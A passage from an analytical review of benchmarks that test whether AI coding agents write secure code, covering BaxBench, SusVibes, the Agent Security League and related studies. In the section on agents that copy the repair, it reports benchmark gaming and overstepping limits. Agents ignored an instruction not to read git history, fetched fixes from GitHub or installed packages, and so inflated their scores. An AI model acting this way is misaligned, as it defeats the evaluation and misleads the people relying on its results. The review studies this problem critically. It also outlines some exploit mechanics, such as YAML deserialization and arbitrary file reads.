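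A less reassuring explanation is that the generated tests sometimes apply a stricter standard. One of the weaknesses they flagged most often was improper input validation, a broad class covering any program that accepts data it should have rejected. In a scenario called Logger, only 4.5% of the working programs passed the test for it. MITRE counts accepting a malformed value as a weakness, but doing so doesn't always let somebody do what the owner meant to forbid. Some of the 16 points may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as insecure.

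One of the researchers manually checked all 71 generated exploits for false alarms and judged only one unsound. That exploit, for the Login scenario, sent an invalid email address and treated any response other than error code 422 as a vulnerability, although the specification also allowed code 401. The mistake had little effect on the totals because only three programs passed the generated functional tests for that scenario. Because of a misleading line in the original specification, one of those tests wrongly required users to be logged in before they could register.

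For 74% of the 164 missed programs, GPT-5 had written a suitable exploit or a first version of one, but the paired check discarded it because the exploit did not reliably distinguish secure from insecure sample programs. GPT-5 failed to consider the flaw in only 9% of the cases. A strict check on exploits reduces false alarms, but it also causes the benchmark to miss more flaws.

Plain-text passwords were the most common flaw among the missed programs. The experts had looked for them in the database, but GPT-5 never suggested doing so. A human expert could easily fill this gap, which is a good reason to combine the two sets of attacks.

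*BaxBench*'s results for individual weaknesses resemble those from Veracode's scanner. In 11 of the 12 scenarios with a generated SQL injection exploit, more than 95% of the working programs withstood it. The models did much worse on cross-site scripting. In five of the six scenarios that tested for it, fewer than 60% of the working programs were safe, and in ImageTransfer only 5.8% were. Since the order is the same with exploits as with a scanner, the difference between the two weaknesses is unlikely to come from Veracode's rules.

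### New scenarios, lower scores

von Arx and colleagues then generated 40 new scenarios, which they published as AutoBaxBench. Each took about two hours and cost 3.90 dollars on average, for a total of less than 160 dollars. A person needs about 15 minutes to check a scenario, a twelfth of the time needed to write one by hand. There are ten easy scenarios with one endpoint each, 20 medium ones with about three, and ten hard ones with about five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest scores of the models they tested:

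| Scenarios | Exploits written by | Programs that work | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench* (28) | Experts | 81% | 60% |
| *BaxBench* (28) | AutoBaxBuilder | 81% | 44% |
| AutoBaxBench, all (40) | AutoBaxBuilder | 83% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy (10) | AutoBaxBuilder | 81% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium (20) | AutoBaxBuilder | 84% | 40% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard (10) | AutoBaxBuilder | 83% | 25% |

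The published headline scores fall from 60% to 36%. Of that 24-point drop, 16 points come from changing the exploits while keeping the applications the same, and the other eight come from the new scenarios. Comparing only the headline scores could therefore exaggerate how much harder the new applications are to write securely.

The joint pass rate is lowest on the hard set, even though the model writes working programs equally often in all sets. Larger programs may be less secure, but the benchmark also tests them for more kinds of weakness, with an average of 3.5 classes in a hard scenario and 2.7 in a medium one. If working programs resisted each class independently and equally often in both sets, the extra attacks alone would lower the secure share of working programs from 48% on the medium set to about 38% on the hard set. The measured share is 30%, so size probably also matters, though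 ten scenarios are too few to estimate how much. The easy set doesn't fit the pattern, since its score is lower than the medium set's.

A model might score better on a benchmark it helped write. To test this, von Arx and colleagues generated another 40 scenarios with Gemini 3 Pro as the lead model and a different group of models writing the sample programs. The two benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91 for the joint pass rate, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers found no sign that models did better on scenarios they had helped create. However, the models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test would correctly rank models that far apart in ability.

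Models with similar scores are harder to rank. AutoBaxBuilder tested the same programs with two sets of its *BaxBench* exploits. With the exploits developed on sample programs in Python, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 43%. With those developed on sample programs in Go, Gemini 3 Pro led by 52% to 48%.

### Small applications and disputed verdicts

Both benchmarks cover only web backends, not mobile apps, command-line tools or programs that control devices. Their applications are also small for backends, averaging 1.9 endpoints in *BaxBench* and 2.9 in AutoBaxBench. By comparison, the 56 tasks of *BackendForge* (2026), which tests whether generated backends meet their specifications, define 2,345 operations, or about 42 per task. Even a basic version of the file-sharing service would need endpoints for logging in, uploading, downloading, sharing and deleting. Flaws that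 arise from the interaction of many such functions are unlikely to appear in a program with two or three.

Denial-of-service attacks, which make an application unusable by exhausting its memory or computing power, caused problems in both benchmarks. The experts' exploits usually tested whether a small request could cause a large jump in memory use, which is a reasonable sign of a flaw. The generated exploits often just sent many requests at once, which increases memory use even on a server without a flaw. Protection against such floods often belongs in the web server's configuration, which the model does not write. von Arx and colleagues judged many of these exploits spurious and excluded all denial-of-service attacks from their main results. Their 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

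It is also unclear when an exploit is thorough enough. Four reviewers, three of them co-authors, examined the tests for 12 scenarios. They considered 97% of the exploits sound and 71% thorough, but their agreement on thoroughness was only 22.6%. If that figure is the share of exploits on which all four gave the same answer, it is no better than chance, because four people who each called 71% of the exploits thorough at random would all agree about 26% of the time. The reviewers had no shared standard for how many attacks a program should have to survive.

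One partial remedy is to use the same attacks across scenarios. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, reused 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios to study whether agents copy existing flaws. They found that separately written exploits could report the same class of weakness inconsistently, so they pooled the attacks for each class and applied the strictest existing criterion for success. This makes scenarios more comparable, but the pool still contains only attacks that a person or model has devised.

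Functional tests can also be wrong, which can lower the joint pass rate. In the original *BaxBench*, a mix-up between seconds and milliseconds made the test for an image converter fail almost every program that set animation timing correctly. Von Arx and colleagues found and corrected this test and one other. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* identifies two scenarios whose security tests are designed to end without a result, so no program written for them can count as secure. If the leaderboard includes both scenarios, a perfect model could score at most 93%.

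Functional tests can fail a program because it is secure. Some *BaxBench* tests register users with the password "pass1", so a program that requires eight characters fails. Others use credit card numbers with an invalid check digit, or start the application with an 11-character secret key. Programs that reject these values may be both usable and secure, but the benchmark counts them as broken. Weak exploits raise the joint pass rate, but unsuitable functional tests lower it, so it is not a strict upper bound on the share of programs that work and are secure.

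*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* includes a small experiment that measured this effect. An agent with a list of security requirements wrote programs for all 28 scenarios in one framework, and 16 passed both kinds of test, compared with 17 for an agent without the requirements. When the tests used longer passwords, a longer secret key and valid card numbers, 20 of the first agent's programs passed, while the second agent's score stayed at 17. The exact gain deserves some caution because the experiment's only author also built the tool that supplied the requirements and chose the new test values after seeing the first results.

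## How are known vulnerabilities turned into tests of coding agents?

The applications in *BaxBench* are small, and a person or a model has to invent every attack on them. Using recorded vulnerabilities can avoid both limits. When an open-source project fixes a flaw, its history contains the vulnerable code, the fixed code and often a test that distinguishes them. A tester can restore the version before the fix, delete the code around the flaw, and ask a coding agent to rewrite it from a description that leaves out security. Hidden functional tests then check that the new code works, and a hidden exploit checks whether the flaw has returned. Yu and colleagues built their 145 tasks this way to test models. The Last Secure Code Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba published in October 2026, applies the method to coding agents and to much larger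 pieces of code.

### Building 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities

Of the 150 vulnerabilities, 115 have public CVE records. Security experts modelled the other 35, all in Java applications, on flaws in their own companies' code. Together they cover Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go. Among the public records, Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and fixes that changed many files and lines, so the benchmark is deliberately harder than a random sample would be.

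Each vulnerability becomes three tasks of different sizes. For example, one Java application has a service that attaches disks by running the system's `mount` command, and the service's original code let an attacker add their own commands. In the function task, the agent rewrites only the method that builds and runs the command. In the file task, the agent rewrites the whole service class, and in the repository task, it rewrites the whole package that contains the class. The median amount of missing code is 94 lines for a function task, 480 for a file task and 2,480 for a repository task.

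In most projects, the "repository" task, which is the largest size, removes only part of the source code. Wu and colleagues limited the missing code to about 8,000 lines, and only 68 of the 150 projects were small enough for them to remove all the source code. In nine projects, only the files that the repair had changed fitted under the limit, so the agent has to write the same files as in the file task.

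If Wu and colleagues had deleted only the lines that the repair changed, the agent would have known where to look for the vulnerability. For the function tasks, they therefore removed the smallest complete function containing each change.

A task's specification can also reveal the repair. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max wrote the specifications from the vulnerable version of each project, without access to the repair. This kept hints about the repair out of the specifications, but a specification based on vulnerable code could require the vulnerability. A second agent, which could see the repair, therefore rewrote any clause that was not true of both the vulnerable and repaired versions. Five security experts then checked every clause, spending 20 to 45 minutes on each vulnerability.

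Finally, Wu and colleagues deleted anything else that contained the answer, including compiled copies of the program, downloaded packages, revealing comments and the project's git history, which records every past change. The agents had no internet access. When an agent finishes, the benchmark starts a fresh container, copies in only the files the agent was allowed to edit, and runs the tests there.

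### Four controls on the tests

The public vulnerabilities came with tests from a collection called CVE-Factory, but the experts found the tests unfit for grading. Many searched the source code for a keyword or an error message instead of attacking the program. One passed after somebody added a single comment to the vulnerable code.

The experts rewrote the tests with the help of Qwen3.8-Max. Every new security test attacks the running program from outside and observes the effect. The functional tests use the same entrance, so an agent that blocks it to stop the attack also fails the functional tests. Wu and colleagues then checked the tests on four pieces of code with known answers:

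| Code under test | Functional tests | Security tests | Problem the control detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable version | Must pass | Must fail | An exploit that does not work |
| Version with the project's repair | Must pass | Must pass | A task that nobody can solve |
| Vulnerable version with the repair pasted in as comments | No requirement | Must fail | Tests that match text |
| Nothing written | Must fail | Must fail | Tests that reward a missing program |

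At the final check, eight of 762 candidate tasks failed the control with nothing written. Most were file tasks in which the service could not start without the missing code, so every attack on it failed and the security tests passed. Wu and colleagues dropped the seven vulnerabilities involved.

These controls show that the tests accept the project's own repair, but not that they accept other secure solutions. Yu and colleagues had checked for this by writing a different secure version of each task. There is some indirect evidence that Wu and colleagues' tests are flexible enough to accept other solutions. In a task from the image library libheif, the code has to handle an empty list. Some agents stopped the search when the list was empty, while another returned a bit depth of zero. The tests accepted both approaches.

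### An archive import that runs a stranger's code

One of the Java file tasks removes the import and export service from a platform that stores configuration settings. The service saves settings as a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and can load them from such an archive. The 208-line specification requires each file to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping", a table of names and values, but lets the agent choose how to parse it.

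The security of the service depends on that choice. A YAML file can contain a tag that names a Java class, and the platform's YAML library, in its default mode, creates an object of any class named in the file. Someone who uploads a hostile archive can therefore make the server write files or contact another computer. The library's safe mode, `SafeConstructor`, rejects these tags.

Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, read eleven related files and wrote a 207-line class that used the default mode. It also wrote a test program, and by running it found that the class reported success with no entries when given a corrupt archive. Kimi-K3 fixed this, and the final version passed all 33 of the model's own checks and all 14 hidden functional tests.

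The four hidden security tests then uploaded archives with hostile tags. Three of the archives created a file on the server, and the fourth made the server send a request to a listener the testers controlled. Kimi-K3's code failed all four tests, and none of the model's own 33 checks had used a hostile archive.

The other agents worked from the same specification. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe mode and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile.

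### Results for six agents

GPT-5.6-Sol ran in the Codex harness, and the other five models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task once, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Tasks that work | Joint pass rate | Joint, function tasks | Joint, file tasks | Joint, repository tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
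| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |

Of the six agents, Kimi-K3 wrote working code most often but secure code least often. On 252 of the 450 tasks (56%), no agent wrote code that both worked and was secure, and all six did so on only 19. The agents were also inconsistent across sizes. Claude Fable 5 avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 18 of 150 cases, so success at one size is weak evidence that a model will avoid the flaw at another.

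Larger tasks were harder to complete, but the resulting code was no less secure. Averaged over the six agents, the share of tasks that worked fell from 93% for functions to 80% for repositories, while the joint pass rate changed little, from 21.7% to 22.7%. The joint rate fell for three of the six in Wu and colleagues' figures, although they write that it was flat or rising for every model. With 150 tasks at each size, most of these differences could be due to chance, and the clearest is GPT-5.6-Sol's rise of almost 11 points.

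Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the vulnerable design, whereas an agent writing a whole module chooses its own design. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The result is also limited because the security tests check for the same single flaw regardless of how much code the agent writes. An agent that writes 2,480 lines has many more chances to introduce a different flaw than one that writes 94, and these tests would miss it.

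Alibaba's Qwen Team supplied the computing power and the Qwen models for the study. Its model wrote the specifications, helped write the tests, and was then evaluated on them. Qwen3.8-Max finished third, which doesn't suggest a large advantage from this overlap but doesn't rule out a small one.

### SusVibes and tests written by developers

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier built a similar benchmark, SusVibes, from Python projects. They started with about 20,000 recorded repairs and ended with 186 tasks from 100 projects. One agent deletes a feature from the vulnerable version of a project, and another writes a request for the missing feature. A third compares the request with the repaired code, line by line. If the repaired code does something the request does not imply, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

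The best agent on SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet in the open-source harness SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and had a joint pass rate of 11.8%. The joint rate fell from 15.4% when the solution changed one file to 3.0% when it changed more than two, although the second figure represents one success in 33 tasks. The tasks with more files contain different vulnerabilities, which may be harder to avoid, so this drop does not contradict the result for larger tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where each vulnerability appears at every size.

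SusVibes does not quite test security by default, because its standard prompt included a general reminder to consider security. More specific help made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which class of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks it solved both correctly and securely rose to 15.1%, while the share it solved correctly, whether or not securely, fell slightly to 55.4%.

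The security tests in SusVibes come from the developers who repaired each flaw. These tests are realistic, but because developers write them for their own repair, the tests may reject a different one. Luca Compagna of Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, found an example in the template library Jinja. The test sends a hostile input and passes only if the code returns an error containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". One agent's code blocked that input and a wider range of others, but its error message was worded differently, so the test counted the code as insecure.

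*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) identified 21 such tasks among the 200 in the first version of SusVibes. Zhao and colleagues later revised the tests by hand to accept other secure solutions, and kept 186 tasks. Tests that match text can therefore pass vulnerable code that contains the right words, as in CVE-Factory, or fail secure code that lacks them, as in SusVibes.

### Agents that copy the repair

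Endor Labs has run a public leaderboard, the Agent Security League, on the SusVibes tasks since April 2026. Compagna first repeated some of the original experiments and got results within about six points of the published ones. Newer models then scored much higher. Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent reached a joint pass rate of 64.0%, compared with 12.5% for the best result in the original study.

The projects still contained their git history, including the fix. The prompt included an instruction not to look at the history, but the logs showed that the agent recovered the solution from it in 163 of the 200 tasks, sometimes with only two or three commands. When Compagna counted those tasks as failures, the joint pass rate dropped to 1.5%.

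The corrected score underestimates what the agent can do, because it counts all 163 tasks with copying as failures, and the agent might have solved some of them without copying. The agent securely solved three of the other 37 tasks, or about 8%. The same model scored 8.4% in a later run in Claude Code, using a prompt with detailed rules against copying.

Removing the history did not fully solve the problem. Some agents downloaded the repaired files from GitHub, and one submitted a solution byte-for-byte identical to the official repair. In June 2026, Compagna found that Claude Opus 4.8 had copied a repaired version of the template library Mako from a folder of installed packages inside the test environment. Wu and colleagues block both routes by deleting installed copies and cutting off the internet.

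The same weakness had inflated the SusVibes team's own leaderboard. When Compagna re-examined its three most secure entries, their joint pass rates fell from 36.5–48.0% to 1.5–5.5%. The uncorrected ranking mostly measured how often the agents looked up the answer.

### Repairs and flaws remembered from training

Public repairs are likely to be in a model's training data, and testers can't delete what the model remembers. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reported 182 confirmed cases in which agents on the leaderboard had recovered an existing repair. In 137 of them, the repair apparently came from the model's memory. The evidence was often hard to explain any other way, such as long comments reproduced word for word or a CVE number that appeared nowhere in the task.

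Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, counts these disqualified solutions as failures, which affects which agent comes first. The article gives two agents' scores with and without this rule. The last column below, calculated from those scores, leaves the disqualified solutions out entirely.

| Model in Claude Code | Joint pass rate, remembered repairs count | Remembered repairs count as failures | Remembered repairs left out |
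|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | 40% |

Opus 5 leads if remembered repairs count as successes, Fable 5.1 leads if they count as failures, and the two agents tie if those tasks are left out. For a company that wants a secure version of an existing open-source feature, a remembered repair is as good as any other. But the owner of the file-sharing service needs to know what an agent does when it has no repair to remember, so leaving out the tasks with remembered repairs makes more sense than assuming the agent would otherwise have failed them.

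Remembering a project's code can also lower an agent's score. Wu and colleagues' experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each agent, and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original code from memory, including its vulnerability. In the libheif task, GPT-5.6-Sol's code, like the original, took the first item from the list without checking that the list had one, and the program crashed on every malformed image. The other five agents added a check.

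Contamination could raise the joint pass rate if a model has memorized the repair, or lower it if the model has memorized the flaw. The experts read only failed attempts, so it is unknown how many of the secure solutions came from memory. The 35 Java applications based on company code are less likely to be in training data, but they have a different mix of weaknesses, so their scores can't isolate the effect of contamination either.

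Compagna suggests disguising the projects by renaming functions, rearranging modules and changing comments. This could stop a model from recognising a project, but the testers would have to check that every exploit and functional test still worked. A more direct remedy is to use vulnerabilities that became public after a model's training ended, although the benchmark would then need new tasks for every generation of models.

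### Progress on a fixed set of tasks

Despite these problems, the Endor Labs leaderboard is useful because it has tested many agents on the same 179 tasks, the original 200 minus 21 whose tests were too strict. After the June corrections, Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, run in March 2026, had produced working code for 84.9% of the tasks, with a joint pass rate of 11.2%. In September, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code produced working code for only slightly more of the tasks, 87.2%, but its joint pass rate was more than three times as high, at 37.4%.

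GPT-6 Astra in Codex was close behind at 34.1%. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, found no copied or remembered repairs among its solutions. The progress is therefore unlikely to come only from memory, though a remembered repair may go undetected if the model writes it differently.

Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates that 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions (42.9%) were secure. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 41.5%. Haynes takes the similarity as a sign that the limit lies in the problem rather than in any one model. Two nearly equal numbers from single runs are weak evidence for that, especially when the scores have been rising.

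Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. When Compagna ran one agent ten times on 20 of the tasks, its joint pass rate ranged from 25% to 35%. The harness can also change scores substantially. Endor Labs reported that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Wu and colleagues tested it only in Claude Code, so their 25.1% may not be the best it can do.

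All these runs included an instruction to follow security best practices, so they do not quite test security by default. The same is true of Zhao and colleagues' own runs.

### The Kabanov study

Ilya Kabanov's study for *The Weather Report*, published in July 2026, used two benchmarks, SusVibes and a test of short pieces of code by Bhatt and colleagues. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, the company initiated and paid for the study.

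Lagonsin and Checkmarx describe the headline figure of 24% to 36% differently. Lagonsin reports it as the share of all answers that were both working and secure, while Checkmarx presents it as the share of the working code that was secure. Because 83% to 95% of the answers worked, Checkmarx's version would mean that between 20% and 34% of all answers were both working and secure. Neither account mentions correcting for copied or remembered repairs, which could have raised the SusVibes part of the score.

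The study's more useful contribution is a comparison of ways to improve the code. On the SusVibes tasks, an instruction to follow security best practices added only one to eight percentage points. A higher reasoning setting did not make the code more secure, and it halved the number of working solutions. Kabanov had more success making the model first write a threat model, a list of possible attacks and defences, which raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

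Some failures suggest that the models had the necessary knowledge. In several cases that Kabanov checked by hand, the model named the right defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. Checkmarx sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that generated code needs outside checking. But the study also found that models can remove many flaws by reviewing their own work, which weakens the case for separate tools.

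The four projects differ in what they asked of the agents and in who supported the work:

| Project | Tasks | Security in the request | Who paid or supplied resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 450, in seven languages | Not mentioned | Alibaba's Qwen Team supplied computing and models |
| Zhao and colleagues | 186, in Python | General reminder | Modal supplied computing, Google gave credits for its models, and HydroX AI gave partial support |
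| Compagna | 179 from the first version of SusVibes | Instruction to follow best practices | Endor Labs runs the leaderboard |
| Kabanov | 200, from two existing benchmarks | Tested with and without | Checkmarx |

### One recorded flaw per task

In every task built from a recorded vulnerability, the tests look for a flaw that somebody has already found. Wu and colleagues use an average of 6.8 security tests per vulnerability, but these vary an attack on the same weakness. In SusVibes, 92% of the tasks each target a single class of vulnerability. An archive importer that used the safe YAML mode would pass even if it let a small archive expand until it filled the server's disk.

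Extra attacks would probably lower the scores, as they did for *BaxBench*. According to Wu and colleagues, another benchmark, SecureAgentBench, adds a scanner to look for weaknesses besides the recorded one. The scanner widens the search, but its false alarms and missed weaknesses also affect the results.

The choice of tasks pushes the score in the other direction, as it did for Yu and colleagues, because every task asks for code that somebody has already written insecurely. For the same reason, these benchmarks have no human baseline.

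The absolute score also depends heavily on the benchmark. In Codex, with a general request for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol had a joint pass rate of 20.1% on Compagna's SusVibes tasks and 46.2% on Wu and colleagues' tasks. The two evaluations differed in the wording of the request, the languages, the weaknesses and the tests. Both benchmarks have agents rebuild code that once contained a known vulnerability, so their scores are more useful for comparing agents on the same tasks than for estimating how much of an agent's code is secure.

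## What counts as secure by default when nobody asked for security?

In a test of security by default, the agent has to work out the security rules for itself. People disagree about how much a benchmark can fairly expect it to infer. Some compare the agent to a competent engineer, who adds obvious protections unasked, while others think a model is not at fault for breaking a rule that nobody stated.

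### The two arguments

One reason to expect AI-written code to include unrequested protections is that people rarely ask for them. In the interviews behind *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), even engineers who could name common vulnerabilities left security out of their first prompts and planned to catch problems in review. A benchmark whose requests spell out the security rules therefore measures a situation that seldom occurs. The argument also assumes that code can follow an unstated security rule and still satisfy the request, and that a reader of the request could recognise the rule. CWEval, a benchmark described in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), never mentions security in its requests, but pairs each one with a reference solution that only works and another that is also secure. The secure solutions establish the first assumption for CWEval's tasks, but they don't show that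 a reader could recognise the rule.

The opposing argument is that the model may lack the information it needs to choose the right defence. For example, whether support staff may open customers' files depends on how the owner runs the business. If the prompt doesn't specify this, the generated code may lock out people who need access. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* distinguishes a capability failure, in which the model cannot write a defence, from a specification failure, in which it could have written the defence but did not infer that the task required it. A low score doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

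If a file-sharing service exposes a customer's tax return to a stranger, the customer suffers the same harm whether the model couldn't write secure code (a capability failure) or wasn't asked to (a specification failure). But a capability failure calls for a better model, while a specification failure may only call for a better request.

### From a bounds check to a decision about access

The hidden rules in Wu and colleagues' tasks differ considerably. The libheif specification doesn't say what the code should return for an empty list. But no owner wants an image reader to crash on a malformed file, and the check, which five of the six agents added, takes one line. The objection about unstated rules is therefore weak here.

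LocalAI, an application for running AI models, is a harder case. Users can give its server an address from which to install a model, and the agent has to write the function that fetches whatever is there. The specification explains how to handle addresses that point to files on the server's own disk, but doesn't limit which files the server may read. The project's fix allows only files inside the models folder. All six agents wrote code that reads any file, and attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol's version retrieved the server's list of user accounts. Almost any limit would have protected that list, so the agents' failure doesn't depend on the exact rule the tests enforce, which an engineer might not guess.

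The verdict is less clear for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent has to rebuild a short block of settings that includes a password. All six agents copied the style of the neighbouring settings, which made the tool print the password in its logs and reports. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the new fields appeared in the output. A careful engineer would hide a field called "password", but the specification lists this block among the settings that appear in those outputs, and an agent could reasonably take that as an instruction to print the password.

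Deciding who may see which record is even harder. In the file-sharing service, each customer's page lists only that customer's files, which is good evidence that customers should be able to open only their own. But nothing in the request shows whether a customer's accountant may open them too.

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether a reasonable owner could want the opposite. No owner wants a server that gives its account list to visitors or a shop that accepts an order for minus three shirts. A benchmark can fairly expect an agent to supply such rules, yet SecurityWeek reports that four of the five coding agents in a test by Tenzai missed the unstated rule that order quantities must be positive. Owners differ over whether an accountant may open a client's files, so to test that rule fairly, the rule must be stated in the request or evident elsewhere in the project.

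However, missing instructions explain only part of the trouble with access control, because models can also fail to implement rules they are given. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports on models that translated written access rules into code. With the baseline method, 60% of the policies that depended on ownership lost the ownership condition. In another type of error, the code for a rule about "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. A talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026) describes coding agents that handled basic authorization reasonably well but struggled with more complex rules "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". In *Reparo* (2026), models that had to infer access policies from existing projects also became less accurate as each decision combined more conditions.

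### Results by type of weakness

Wu and colleagues grouped their 150 vulnerabilities into eight families and pooled the results of the six agents:

| Weakness family | Vulnerabilities | Tasks that work | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (reading or writing outside the permitted memory) | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
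| Deserialization (turning outside data into program objects) | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery (making the server fetch what an attacker chooses) | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The last two figures amount to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where each defence comes from. A bounds check is part of writing a loop well, so agents often include it without reasoning about attackers. The code doesn't contain the policy on which data a program may reveal.

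This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Within the injection family, the joint pass rate was 34.7% for operating-system commands but only 4.9% for code injection, where a program runs text from outside as code, even though avoiding that mistake rarely depends on an owner's private policy. Agents also did about as well on incorrect authorization (20.4%) as on SQL injection (19.4%), which has a standard remedy. The families also differ in programming language, since almost all the C tasks concern memory safety.

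The very low figures at the bottom probably reflect both poor security and underspecified tasks. Each task has a solution, but the people who wrote the repairs already knew about the attacks. The LocalAI failure looks like poor security, while the syft failure is partly due to the specification. Two cases are too few to show whether the results for the other 13 vulnerabilities in these families reflect poor security, underspecified tasks or both. All five agents in Tenzai's test also introduced server-side request forgery, so that problem isn't limited to this benchmark.

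A more direct test would be to add the missing policy to each specification, for example by limiting LocalAI to files in the models folder, and run the agents again. If they then passed, the omission caused their earlier failures. Wu and colleagues tried something less specific.

### One added sentence

They reran four of the models on all 450 tasks with an added sentence asking that the code also be "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

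| Model | Joint pass rate, no reminder | Joint pass rate, with reminder | Change in tasks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

For three of the four models, the sentence raised the joint pass rate by 15 to 22 points with almost no loss of working code. Like Claude Opus 4.5 on *BaxBench*, these models could write defences that they had left out by default. The sentence contained nothing about any particular vulnerability, so this result weakens the claim that the tasks' security requirements were impossible to infer.

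The models still failed most tasks. The three that improved reached about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, but scores on server-side request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models lack secure-coding knowledge even when reminded. That may be true of some failures, but a general reminder doesn't specify which files a server may read, so we can't tell from this run whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge or because it wasn't given the policy.

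*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* gave a coding agent a list of security requirements selected from the wording of each task, rather than just a reminder. On 59 short Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The agent's code failed all nine log-injection tests without the list and passed all nine with it. Veracode's scanner passes only about an eighth of completions for that weakness, so models may score low there more because they leave out the protection than because they can't write it. The joint pass rate rose only from 20.3% to 30.5%, which was not statistically significant, and a language model judged the results. Zhao and colleagues found that security hints helped less on SusVibes.

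Inferring unstated rules may be a skill that models can learn. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6-Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks for which both wrote working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security requirement. GPT-5.6-Sol's security advantage tended to be larger on tasks where it planned for that requirement more often, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.65 for writing a relevant defence and only 0.19 for testing.

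These correlations don't show that planning causes security, but Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen on the missing steps. Some training examples required the model to list the security requirements implied by a purely functional description. The full training recipe raised Qwen's joint pass rate by 6.9 points on *BaxBench* and by 11.5 points on SusVibes tasks with weakness classes absent from the training. A reader can therefore infer at least some unstated security requirements from an ordinary request.

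*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security company IOActive, tested how much detail a security instruction needs. Flood gave nine models prompts at six levels, from no mention of security to worked examples and a request for self-review. Compared with prompts that didn't mention security, both Claude models scored three to seven points higher at every other level, while CodeLlama 34B scored four to seven points lower. But when Flood gave models identical prompts five times, the best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average, about as much as most of these effects. The study also used detectors that examine the text of the code, and reports no tests of whether the programs worked. Its main ranking put StarCoder2, an older and much smaller model, above GPT-5.4. The design is too weak to support Flood's advice about which level suits which model.

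### Searching for requests that go wrong

The rate at which a model writes vulnerable code also depends on what people ask it for. Suppose that requests fall into several kinds, that kind *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of all requests, and that a share *v*ᵢ of the resulting programs is vulnerable. The overall rate is

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

Suppose 90% of everyday requests are routine and lead to vulnerable code 5% of the time, while the other 10% are risky and lead to vulnerable code 60% of the time. The overall rate in everyday use is then 10.5%. A benchmark that includes only the risky requests would give 60% for the same model, which is correct for those requests but doesn't describe everyday use.

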